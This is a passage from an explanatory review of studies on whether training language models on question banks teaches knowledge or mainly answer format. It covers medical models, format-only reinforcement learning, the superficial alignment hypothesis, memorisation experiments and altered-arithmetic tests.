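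Free-answer training mostly didn't raise multiple-choice scores, and the researchers suspect that it taught the expected form of an answer and little medicine. They may be right, but this test isn't enough to show it. On the Alzheimer's questions, Llama 2 fell to 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so it had probably become worse at picking an option, whatever it had learned about the disease. The free-answer bank was also only a quarter the size of the other. And free-answer training can raise multiple-choice scores, as the open questions in the German law bank did.

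### Close counterparts in the training data

Subramanian and colleagues warn that their models' ability to generalise may be overstated, because some questions in the unseen tests had close counterparts in MedMCQA. They searched for counterparts with software that measures similarity of meaning and checked the matches by hand. They found counterparts for 6 of the 92 ophthalmology questions, 12 of the 265 on clinical knowledge and 17 of the 100 on medical genetics.

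They then looked at questions that Llama 2 had answered incorrectly before the multiple-choice training and correctly after it. Twelve of these had a close counterpart in the question bank. Seven of the twelve were near-duplicates with identical answers, and the other five would have required some clinical understanding.

According to the paper's main text, similar examples can explain about 60% of the improvement. This figure seems to be the seven out of twelve, which is a share of the corrected questions with counterparts, not of the whole improvement. Across the three tests, Llama 2 answered about 74 more questions correctly after training than before, and seven near-duplicates would be roughly a tenth of that. The search may have missed some matches, but on these figures leakage explains much less than 60% of the gain.

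Ophthalmology is the exception. Llama 2's score there rose by only four questions, and five of the questions it newly got right closely resembled ones in the question bank. Without those five, it might not have improved.

The two specialist tests are also too small to support much. The standard error of a score, which measures how far it would typically vary with a different sample of questions, is

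standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers. For Llama 2 after training, this gives about 5 points on the 92 ophthalmology questions and 8 points on the 40 Alzheimer's questions. The gains were 4 and 10 points, or four extra correct answers on each test. Subramanian and colleagues' claim that the training generalises "even" to unseen specialist fields therefore has little behind it in the case of this model.

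Another model, MPT, went from 22.5% to 70.0% on the Alzheimer's questions, far too large a gain to be chance. But it started near the guessing rate and was at chance across the whole benchmark, so it may not have been able to answer multiple-choice questions before the training. Flan-T5's score on the Alzheimer's test fell from 82.5% to 75.0% with this training.

### From exams to clinical documents

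Reading patients' notes is closer to doctors' daily work than answering multiple-choice questions, so it matters more whether a medical model does better with notes. Jeong and colleagues tried ten medical models on eight tests based on patients' notes. The tasks included working out what an abbreviation stands for and deciding whether a note shows that the patient has diabetes. In the three-shot setting, which covered only the three tests with short notes, medical models won 26.7% of comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%.

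After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the clinical-note questions, 90.7% of comparisons were ties, 6.7% were wins and 2.7% were losses. Both kinds of model did well by then, which left little room for a difference. Still, a developer who has training examples for a clinical task apparently gains little by starting from a medical model.

A few of the ten models were trained partly on exam questions. The training data for the three Med42 models included several exam question banks, among them MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA. It also included medical flashcards and general instructions. Clinical-Camel was trained on 4,000 MedQA questions, along with conversations and research articles.

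Clinical-Camel appeared to transfer well to the clinical tests only when the prompt contained no solved examples. In that setting, it beat its base model, Llama 2, on seven of the eight tests. On the three tests also run with three examples in the prompt, it won none and lost two, although it must have won at least two of them without examples. Llama 2 had received no instruction tuning and often couldn't produce a suitable answer without examples. Clinical-Camel's training had probably fixed mainly that problem.

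The Med42 results are more mixed. The older 70-billion-parameter version, also built on Llama 2, won two of the three tests when the prompt contained examples, but tied on all eight after fine-tuning. The newer version of that size, built on Llama 3, lost two of three with examples in the prompt, but won three of eight and lost none after fine-tuning. This fine-tuning result is the study's best sign that exam practice can help with clinical notes, but it comes from only one of ten models, and that model's training data included plenty besides exams.

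*Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024, revised October 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 12 medical models on six tasks. The three simpler tasks use short texts and include listing a patient's problems and summarising a patient's question. The three harder tasks use long hospital documents and include explaining a discharge summary to a patient and assigning the official codes for diagnoses.

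Eleven of the 12 models did worse than their base model on at least one task, and four did worse on every task they attempted. The table compares the clinical results of six models with the average gains that earlier work reported for them on three medical question-answering benchmarks.

| Medical model | Exam-style benchmarks | Simpler clinical tasks | Harder clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
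| BioMistral-7B-DARE | +4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 |
| Med42-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| Aloe-8B | +2.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

All six medical models had improved on the exam-style benchmarks, but only two improved on both kinds of clinical task. Those two were built on an early version of Mistral-7B, a weaker model than the others started from. A later general-purpose version of Mistral beat both on most of the tasks. Dada and colleagues conclude that better general training matters more than biomedical training, which seems right for these models.

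The errors suggest that the models' general behaviour had worsened more than their medical knowledge. Med42-70B scored 79 points lower than its base model on a task that checks whether a model recognises when a patient's record doesn't contain the answer. This probably accounts for most of its 27-point drop on the long patient records. Other models invented diagnosis codes by counting upwards from a real one, or kept repeating the same words.

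Training on an exam bank might well encourage the first of these errors, because every exam question has a correct option and so gives the model no practice in saying that information is missing. However, models with other training data made the same error, and Dada and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't test whether other settings, or asking the models to reason step by step, would have changed the results.

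### Newer medical models

Newer models are a fairer test of question banks because many of them learn from exam questions with worked reasoning. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A stronger model writes out the reasoning behind each answer, the medical model learns to imitate that reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewards the medical model for its own good answers.

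It is hard to tell how much specialising a model in medicine adds to its exam scores. General-purpose models can already pass standard medical exams or come close to experts on them, and Ren and colleagues note that researchers have tested the newer methods on different benchmarks and under different conditions.

High exam scores don't reliably carry over to clinical work. Ren and colleagues also built MR-Bench, a set of clinical decisions drawn from real hospital data, and report a "pronounced gap" between models' exam performance and their accuracy on it. Part of the gap may be due to the hospital questions being harder. We can't tell from the gap whether medical training helped, because that requires paired comparisons.

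*MedMeta* (2026) tests models on writing the conclusion of a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. When the models received source material, neither experts nor model judges found a significant difference between MedGemma and the general-purpose Gemma. When the models had to rely on what they already knew, the judges rated MedGemma significantly higher. This is what we would expect if medical training had mainly improved recall, because knowing more facts is less of an advantage when the relevant studies are supplied. If the training had made MedGemma better at weighing medical evidence, it should have kept its lead when given the source material.

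The results also vary between related subjects. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026) tested models meant for use in African countries. Fine-tuning raised the overall rating from 4.07 to 4.27 in maternal health but lowered it from 4.25 to 4.03 in vaccination. The maternal health model was trained on over 36,000 examples and the vaccination model on over 9,000, which may partly explain the difference. Clinicians' overall preference scores for the fine-tuned vaccination model and its base were almost identical, at 4.16 and 4.14.

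Ratings of written answers also have problems. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Qwen models at 18 points each during continued pretraining on German medical text, so its evidence about question banks is again indirect. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to compare each model's written answers with those of the original model, and measured accuracy on multiple-choice exams separately.

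The judge's preference for the trained models reached 90% of its eventual rise after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training. The difference in speed narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is only suggestive. But Doll and colleagues also scored the models on 180 health conversations using criteria written by physicians, and only two of the eight, those with the clearest exam gains, finished above their original versions. A model can evidently learn to sound like a doctor before it knows much more medicine, and a judge may prefer its answers because of how they sound.

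The newer paired comparisons don't overturn the older conclusion. They show that medical models have an advantage in some settings, but no advantage or a disadvantage in others.

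## Experiments that separate knowledge from answer format

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60% of a test's questions, but the scoring program can read only half of its responses because the rest ramble, stop early or leave out the required letter. If unreadable responses are equally common whether or not the model has learned the answer, it scores 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%. Some training then makes 97% of its responses readable without teaching it any new answers, and its score nearly doubles to 0.60 × 0.97 = 58%.

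The share of responses that the program can read is the format correctness, and in general

score = format correctness × accuracy among readable responses

The score and the format correctness therefore determine the accuracy among readable responses. Guessing makes the effect larger. If the questions have four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the same training raises its score from 35% to 68%.

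The calculation is rough because a model may ramble mostly on questions it can't answer, in which case its readable responses would overstate its knowledge. A better method is to change the format, or train the model on the format alone, without changing what it knows.

### One example per task

An early experiment produced results close to the invented numbers above. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained T5, a small and now very old model, on several hundred language tasks, then tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Many of the test tasks required picking a label from a short list.

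Before training, 27% of the model's responses to the labelling tasks were permitted labels, and 12.78% exactly matched the correct label. Training on a single example from each practice task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. With 200 examples per task, exact matches rose only to 52%.

Dividing the scores by format correctness shows that about 47% of readable responses were correct before training and 44% after one example per task. The first 30-point gain therefore came from readability alone. Picking a permitted label at random would have scored 42.6%, so the model was barely better than chance at this stage. The later rise to 52% is smaller but better evidence of learning, because format correctness had almost no room left to improve.

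Kung and Peng removed everything from the task definitions except the permitted labels, and the trained models did almost as well on the labelling tasks as with the full definitions. Solved examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as the model trained on at most 50 items per task.

Format can reverse the ranking of two models. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on the labelling tasks, against 44.3% for a version of T5 trained on ten examples per task. But only 65% of T0's responses were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced both models to choose from the permitted labels, T0 rose to 51.3% and T5 to 47.1%. Dividing T0's original score by its format correctness predicts 52.7%, so the rough calculation works well in this case.

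### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which formats to use with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). A developer who believed this would expect a question bank to improve exam technique and little else.

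Chat is a poor test of the superficial alignment hypothesis because judges of chat responses care a lot about style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite answers instead. They trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on 100, 1,000 or all of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems, and had GPT-4o sort each model's wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling up to the full set.

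Across several models and tasks, accuracy P grew with the number of training examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. This can't continue forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it looks nothing like a gain that ends after 100 examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared a model trained on 1,000 general chat examples with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The chat model scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the mathematics model scored 46.5%, yet GPT-4o rated the chat model's responses better 84.4% of the time. Some of the 32-point accuracy gap may be due to format, since only the mathematics examples showed GSM8K's answer layout.

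Format and reasoning are also hard to separate here. In the version of GSM8K they used, the worked solutions split each problem into smaller questions, which is both a layout and a good way to solve the problem. A model that picks it up will make fewer reasoning errors even if it has learned no new mathematics. A question bank whose answers are single letters doesn't give a model this help.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment by adjusting only a model's final layer, which converts its internal state into a choice of words. This made the model's output safe and inoffensive, but the model still scored well below one given the full training on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

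Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't accept that the final layer is the right place to draw the line, and propose a definition based on information instead. For a task T, a target score δ and a pretrained model θ, they define the remaining complexity as

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that, given θ, scores at least δ on T

On one view, later training is superficial if a short program is enough to get a high score from the model on a task that would be very hard without it. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program gives an upper limit.

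The pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A course in school mathematics would not fit in 545 bytes, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve the problems.

A short program can still teach a concept. Bayes' rule, written as a formula in words, takes little more than 100 characters, and a model that lacked the rule would gain a great deal from it. The program's length limits how many separate facts it can supply, so this is good evidence that training adds few facts, but weaker evidence about rules.

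Other results in the same study fit the hypothesis less well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get at most 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and that score required a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After its developers' full post-training, the model scored 82.8%. That post-training included GSM8K's training problems, so practice for this particular test may explain part of the 24-point difference. But format seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the earlier programs had already taught the model how to answer.

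The strong form of the hypothesis looks wrong for mathematics. A weaker form has held up well: a small amount of training produces a large initial improvement, mostly by giving the model access to abilities it already had.

### Training on format alone

Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test of the first jump. The model writes its own responses to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers usually reward correct answers, but they can instead reward any readable answer, right or wrong.

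*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried both kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a bank of 1,209 mathematics problems. The table shows results for four of the paper's six tests, using the better of two runs for the format reward. MATH500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, AMC is an easier competition than AIME, and Minerva Math consists of university-level science problems.

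| Test | Before training | Reward for any readable answer | Reward for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% |

The format reward produced more than three quarters of the gain on MATH500 and AMC, about two fifths on Minerva Math, and only about 15% on AIME, though AIME has just 30 problems. The low share on AIME makes sense because a model can only lose marks through bad formatting on problems it could otherwise solve, and it could solve few of the AIME problems.

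"Format" here includes reaching an answer at all, as well as putting it in the right place. Wang and colleagues had another model look for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's responses. It found one in 35.8% of them, almost the same as the official score of 36.0%, so correct answers in the wrong place don't explain the points the untrained model lost. About 40% of the responses ended in repetition, and many probably never reached an answer. Llama 3.2, which repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, gained less than 5 points on MATH500 when trained on the same bank with the reward for correct answers.

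Wang and colleagues reduced the question bank to a single problem. Repeatedly rewarding right answers to it raised Qwen's score on MATH500 to 73.6%, which matched its score after training on the whole bank. Scores rose in algebra, geometry and number theory. One problem can't teach all three, so the gain came from what Qwen had already learned. Qwen may have seen some of the MATH500 problems during pretraining, so the training could have brought out remembered answers as well as reasoning.

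It is useful to score every response twice. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang et al., 2026) counts a response as strictly correct if the right answer is inside the required tags, and as leniently correct if the right answer appears anywhere. Brief reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small Qwen model's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and its use of the tags from 9.2% to 53.3%, but its lenient accuracy changed much less.

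Du and colleagues then looked for the internal features that training had strengthened most. These features mainly responded to step breaks, answer delimiters and arithmetic symbols. When the researchers artificially strengthened these features in the original model, its strict accuracy rose to 19.2% without any training on problems.

With 2,000 more steps of training, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then, the model used the tags 98% of the time and its strict accuracy was also 40.8%, so formatting can't explain this later gain. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean the model solved only 13 more.

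However, more right answers don't necessarily mean new ability. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that another Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model without reinforcement learning solved all 29 at least once. Training had made the model reliable on problems it could previously solve only some of the time. This is a real improvement for users, but it isn't what we would expect if the bank had supplied a missing concept.

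Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separated format from content in the supervised training that usually comes before reinforcement learning. They trained OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) on GSM8K solutions that were either correct or had errors inserted. The scores below are the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

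The model scored 43.6% when trained on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution contained errors. The errors would have done no harm if this stage taught only layout, so the model evidently also imitates the mathematics in its training answers, including bad mathematics. But after reinforcement learning on the original GSM8K problems, models from both groups scored about 60%.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the solutions with eight three-line examples containing nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on these examples scored 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the one that started with correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for one with no supervised training. A model that started with eight correct sums scored 60.9%. There is no obvious reason for wrong sums to work better than correct ones, so much of that 8-point difference may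 be chance. But nearly all the other sets of simple sums, with up to 256 examples, also beat the full GSM8K solutions. To prepare this model for reinforcement learning, a handful of examples showing the layout was at least as good as thousands of worked solutions.

The question bank was still useful, because the reinforcement learning needed thousands of GSM8K problems with correct answers to check against. The result suggests that the problems mattered more than the solutions written for them.

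### The same practice for every model

Differences in format practice can also make one model look more knowledgeable than another, which was the concern of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in their comparison of 56 pretrained models. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy on the benchmark. C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens. Below a certain amount of compute, represented by c, models do no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of r. Above that amount, accuracy grows at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise.

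The newer models' leads of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K are estimates of θ. The researchers chose November 2023 as the cutoff because developers began reporting practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining around then. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the conclusion.

They then trained every model for three passes on the same multiple-choice or mathematics practice questions and fitted the equation again. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and many rose from chance accuracy to well above it. θ fell to nearly zero on both benchmarks.

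To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the gap themselves by training copies of the older models on the practice material for one pass. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When the copies and originals then both received the full practice, the difference disappeared again.

They recommend this adjustment for comparing models in general, and it can change their rankings a great deal. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. The adjustment takes a lot of computing, since training all the models took about 10,000 hours on high-end chips. It also assumes that a model with plenty of earlier practice gains nothing from more. The main evidence for this assumption is that the older models caught up, which is also the result that the assumption is supposed to explain.

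A different experiment avoids this problem because it needs no extra training. ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, come with four possible answers per question, but evaluators usually don't show these to the model. Instead, they use cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as its choice. For the screening question about a positive test, evaluators would compare the probabilities of "9%" and "90%" as the next words. In the MMLU style, they show the model all four options, and it has to produce a letter.

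Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant advantage on ARC or HellaSwag with cloze scoring. When the same questions were presented in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. This gap disappeared after all the models had practised on the multiple-choice items.

When the researchers did the reverse and used cloze scoring for MMLU itself, the newer models' lead shrank and was no longer significant. The questions and correct answers hadn't changed, so if the newer models had known more of the facts, they should have kept at least some of their lead.

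The older models lacked the skill of comparing the options and matching their choice to its letter, even though every MMLU prompt began with five solved examples that showed the format.

### What the practice taught

Changing how the questions are presented can't teach a model anything, so it provides strong evidence that the MMLU gap was mostly due to format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also conclude that newer models are ahead on GSM8K because they have trained more on the test task. They may well be right, but this doesn't show whether the training taught format or mathematics. GSM8K has no answer options to hide, and the researchers report no second format that closes the gap without training. Their result depends on training with 600,000 practice problems, and several things suggest that these taught mathematics too.

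The number of examples, 600,000, is one reason to doubt that the older models needed only to learn the answer layout. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, formatting errors on GSM8K levelled off at about 100 examples, and 600,000 is 6,000 times as many. The experiment used later models than most of those in the comparison, so the older ones may have needed more than 100 examples, but probably not thousands of times more.

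The practice material was also close to the test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that part of it came from MetaMath, which extends GSM8K's training problems. Some of the gain may therefore be skill at GSM8K's kinds of word problem, which is broader than familiarity with the answer format but narrower than general mathematical ability.

Results on harder tests were mixed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran the practised models on five more benchmarks without changing the practice material. The newer models' lead vanished on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but on the hardest problems in MATH it shrank by a third and remained significant. The researchers suggest that the practice problems contained less of the mathematical notation used in MATH. The newer models may also have learned mathematics in pretraining that school problems can't teach. The experiment doesn't distinguish between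 these explanations.

Results on MMLU-Pro show that a mismatch between practice and test formats can affect the gap between models. The newer models' lead on this benchmark also remained significant after practice, at 2.4 points. But MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice items had four. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each question, the lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

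The statistical evidence is also weaker for GSM8K. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how much of the newer models' lead was unrelated to practice. The estimate was close to zero for both benchmarks, but the standard error was 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K, so the GSM8K data are still compatible with a true difference of 6 points.

Training the older models on fewer problems would have helped show why they improved. If they had caught up on GSM8K after 100 problems each, learning the answer format would be the natural explanation. If they had needed tens of thousands, most of the gain would have to come from something else, which would be evidence that a large question bank can teach mathematics.

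### One fact in several formats

The same models scored differently under cloze scoring and letter choices, which raises the question of whether a model that learns a fact in one format can use it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, at 105 stages of its training. Each stage covered every fact in six formats: continuing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing from four options, picking out a wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true.

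They counted a fact as available in a format once the model gave the correct answer a high enough probability, averaged over ten wordings. They counted the model as competent in a format once a quarter of the facts were available in it. If the model kept each fact in one place and used it for every purpose, then

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, any other format), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the stage at which fact f becomes available in format t, and E(t) is the stage at which the model becomes competent in that format. In words, once the model knows the fact somewhere and can handle the new format, it should be able to give the fact in the new format too.

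The model failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that the researchers could test. The failure rate was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The two models also failed in between a third and a half of cases under stricter and looser definitions of "available".

Facts that first appeared in a format where the model had to produce the answer carried over to other formats much more often than facts that first appeared in a format where it only had to recognise the answer. Setting aside true-or-false judgements, which the model learned late, the rates were 40% to 90% for the first group and 3% to 42% for the second. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it, so the model may have known the second group of facts less well.

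This suggests that open questions are better than multiple choice for a question bank meant to teach knowledge that works in other settings. The German law bank fits this, since training on its open questions raised multiple-choice scores. But the OLMo study looked at ordinary training on simple facts and did not vary the format of a question bank. Training on the free-answer medical bank also mostly failed to raise multiple-choice scores, which is a reason not to treat this as a rule.

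The researchers also found signs of the separation inside other models. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of components whose removal would stop the model from answering. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing such a set cut accuracy on facts about countries' languages by 29% to 89% in the targeted format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%.

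In one test on a Gemma model, removing the components for a question's format lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered immediately, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for other formats, however, did more harm when the model reasoned, so it was probably drawing on knowledge tied to those formats too. Evaluators who want to know whether a model has learned a concept should therefore let it reason first, because an immediate answer may draw on knowledge tied to only one format.

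Researchers can also hold the format fixed and supply the knowledge. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) presents 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs by one artist nominated for a certain award. It scores the layout of the list separately from the facts, which can appear anywhere in the response. A combined score measures how many of the listed items are right and how many are missing.

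Without extended reasoning, none of the 34 models tested reached 37% on the combined score. Every model improved by a large margin when the prompt included the Wikipedia page containing the answer. The models could compile a list when they had the facts, so training them on list formatting would probably have helped little.

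## Experiments on when memorised answers generalise

When a model trained on web text correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned the fact from a biography or memorised the answer from the same question in its training data. Filtering out such questions doesn't rule out memorisation, because reworded or translated versions can remain. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing the facts or rules themselves, so that they know exactly what the model was trained on.

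### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence for each fact. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

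The models could recite the biographies almost perfectly. But when each person had only one biography, the models answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. When each person had five biographies, which gave the same facts in different wording and sentence order, the models answered 96.6% of the same questions. Varying only the wording raised the score to 41%, and varying only the sentence order across five versions raised it to 70%. Using a larger model and repeating the single biographies 1,350 times didn't help.

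To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state at various points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was easier to retrieve, and the model answered 33% of birth-date questions correctly. When the model had been trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could read all six facts before the biography had stated any of them.

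The timing of the questions also mattered. In a separate experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the biographies and the questions together, with four question entries for every biography. Even with one biography per person, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half of the people, who had never appeared in the question bank. It learned the answers in the question bank first and only later connected them to the biographies, which the researchers compare to studying to pass the test.

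A question bank can teach a model to retrieve facts that the bank never mentions, but only if the model has stored them in a form it can use to answer questions. If a hospital's treatment protocol appeared once in the pretraining data, training on questions about other protocols may not be enough for the model to recall it. But not every fact may need to appear in several versions. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people, accuracy also rose for people who had just one.

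These models were tiny and were trained only on biographies. One advantage of the dataset, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapted it, is that no fact can be derived from another, so a correct answer must come from recall. The biographies are therefore good for studying memory, but they can't show whether a model has learned a domain concept, which is useful because it lets the model derive answers.

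### Facts memorised under a meaningless cue

Varied texts aren't always necessary. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise invented facts. For the fact that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross, the training text was just "Gene Finley", a meaningless marker and "Cody Ross", repeated 20 times. The model learned 100 facts this way for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author.

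The researchers then trained the model for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, this time with a meaningful prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Afterwards, it could answer 76% of questions about facts left out of this second phase, compared with 36% across the test prompts before the phase began. It also did well on questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. A stricter measure is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. For facts left out of the second phase, this probability rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the practised wording, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wordings.

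In one test, the second phase used a single fact with a single prompt. After eight passes over that example, the model answered about three quarters of the questions about authors, even when they were worded in new ways. The example contained nothing about the other 99 authors, so the second phase must have taught the model what the marker meant and given it access to facts it already had.

This may seem to contradict the biography experiments, in which models could not retrieve facts they had memorised. The most likely explanation is that the marker sentences put the person's name directly before the answer, so the model had no other sentences to rely on. The Qwen model had also already learned ordinary language, including the meaning of "mother".

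Wu and colleagues conclude that more memorisation leads to better generalisation. This is partly because a model can't retrieve what it hasn't learned. After three passes in the first phase, the model could recall only 48% of the author facts even with the marker, and it later answered 35% of questions in new wordings. After six passes, it recalled all the facts and answered 89% of the questions. After ten, it answered 98%. The gain from six to ten passes is better evidence for their claim, because recall was already perfect after six.

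Combining the stored facts was much harder. To say where someone's child studied, the model had to recall who the child was and where that child studied. It was right 14% of the time, both without the rote phase and after 5, 10 or 15 passes of memorising the family facts. After 20 passes it was right 36% of the time, but a multiple-choice version of the test showed no such jump. When the prompt contained both facts, the model was right 95% of the time. A medical model could have the same trouble applying Bayes' rule if it has memorised a disease's prevalence and a test's error rates separately.

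### Altered arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sums they couldn't answer from recall. It took simple sums from GSM8K and changed the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. One rule flips the sign of every result, so 12 + 9 = −21. Another swaps two digits in the question and again in the result. If the digits are 1 and 2, then 12 + 9 becomes 21 + 9, which gives 30. The model sees several worked examples and must infer the rule to answer a new sum.

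The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,500 sets of eight examples for each rule. Accuracy on the training material improved for most rules, by up to 60.6 points. Accuracy on new sums under the same rules generally improved much less, and for digit swapping it fell by 21.4 points. Sign flipping was the exception, with a gain of 55.1 points.

They then trained the model on eight rules and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy fell by 25.5 points when the ninth rule was digit swapping and rose by 0.4 when it was modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division. Sign flipping again did well, gaining 31.3 points. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others.

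O'Brien and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen but compared the result with Qwen Instruct, which had received general instruction tuning. The negative figures, such as the drop of 25.5 points, therefore don't necessarily mean that the training destroyed an ability, because the base model may never have been as good at the task as Qwen Instruct. The comparison does show that thousands of rule-finding examples taught the base model less about finding a new rule than general instruction tuning did.

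What each model already knew helps explain the contrast with the marker experiment. Wu's model had memorised all the test answers and needed only a way to retrieve them. O'Brien's model had no stored answers for the ninth rule, a held-out concept that it had to work out and then apply. Failing on that rule doesn't show that the model learned nothing about the other eight. The weak results on new sums under practised rules are more troubling for question banks, because a bank that teaches a concept should at least help with new items on the same concept.

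Memorised knowledge can also make it harder for a model to apply new rules. In another test without fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the operators with arbitrary letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. With eight examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen Instruct scored 57.8%, compared with 16.5% when familiar symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings. On the nine altered rules, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics scored 25.3%, slightly below the general model's 29.1%, and unlike the general model it didn't improve with more examples.

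Larger models are far better at this. GPT-5 scored 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512, without fine-tuning on the task. The experiment is therefore evidence about what this kind of training adds to a small model, and doesn't show that language models in general can't infer unfamiliar rules.

### Documents in place of questions

If varied texts make facts easier to retrieve, a developer could generate varied documents instead of a question bank. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with a method called EntiGraph. They started with 265 articles and short books totalling about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the length of the originals.

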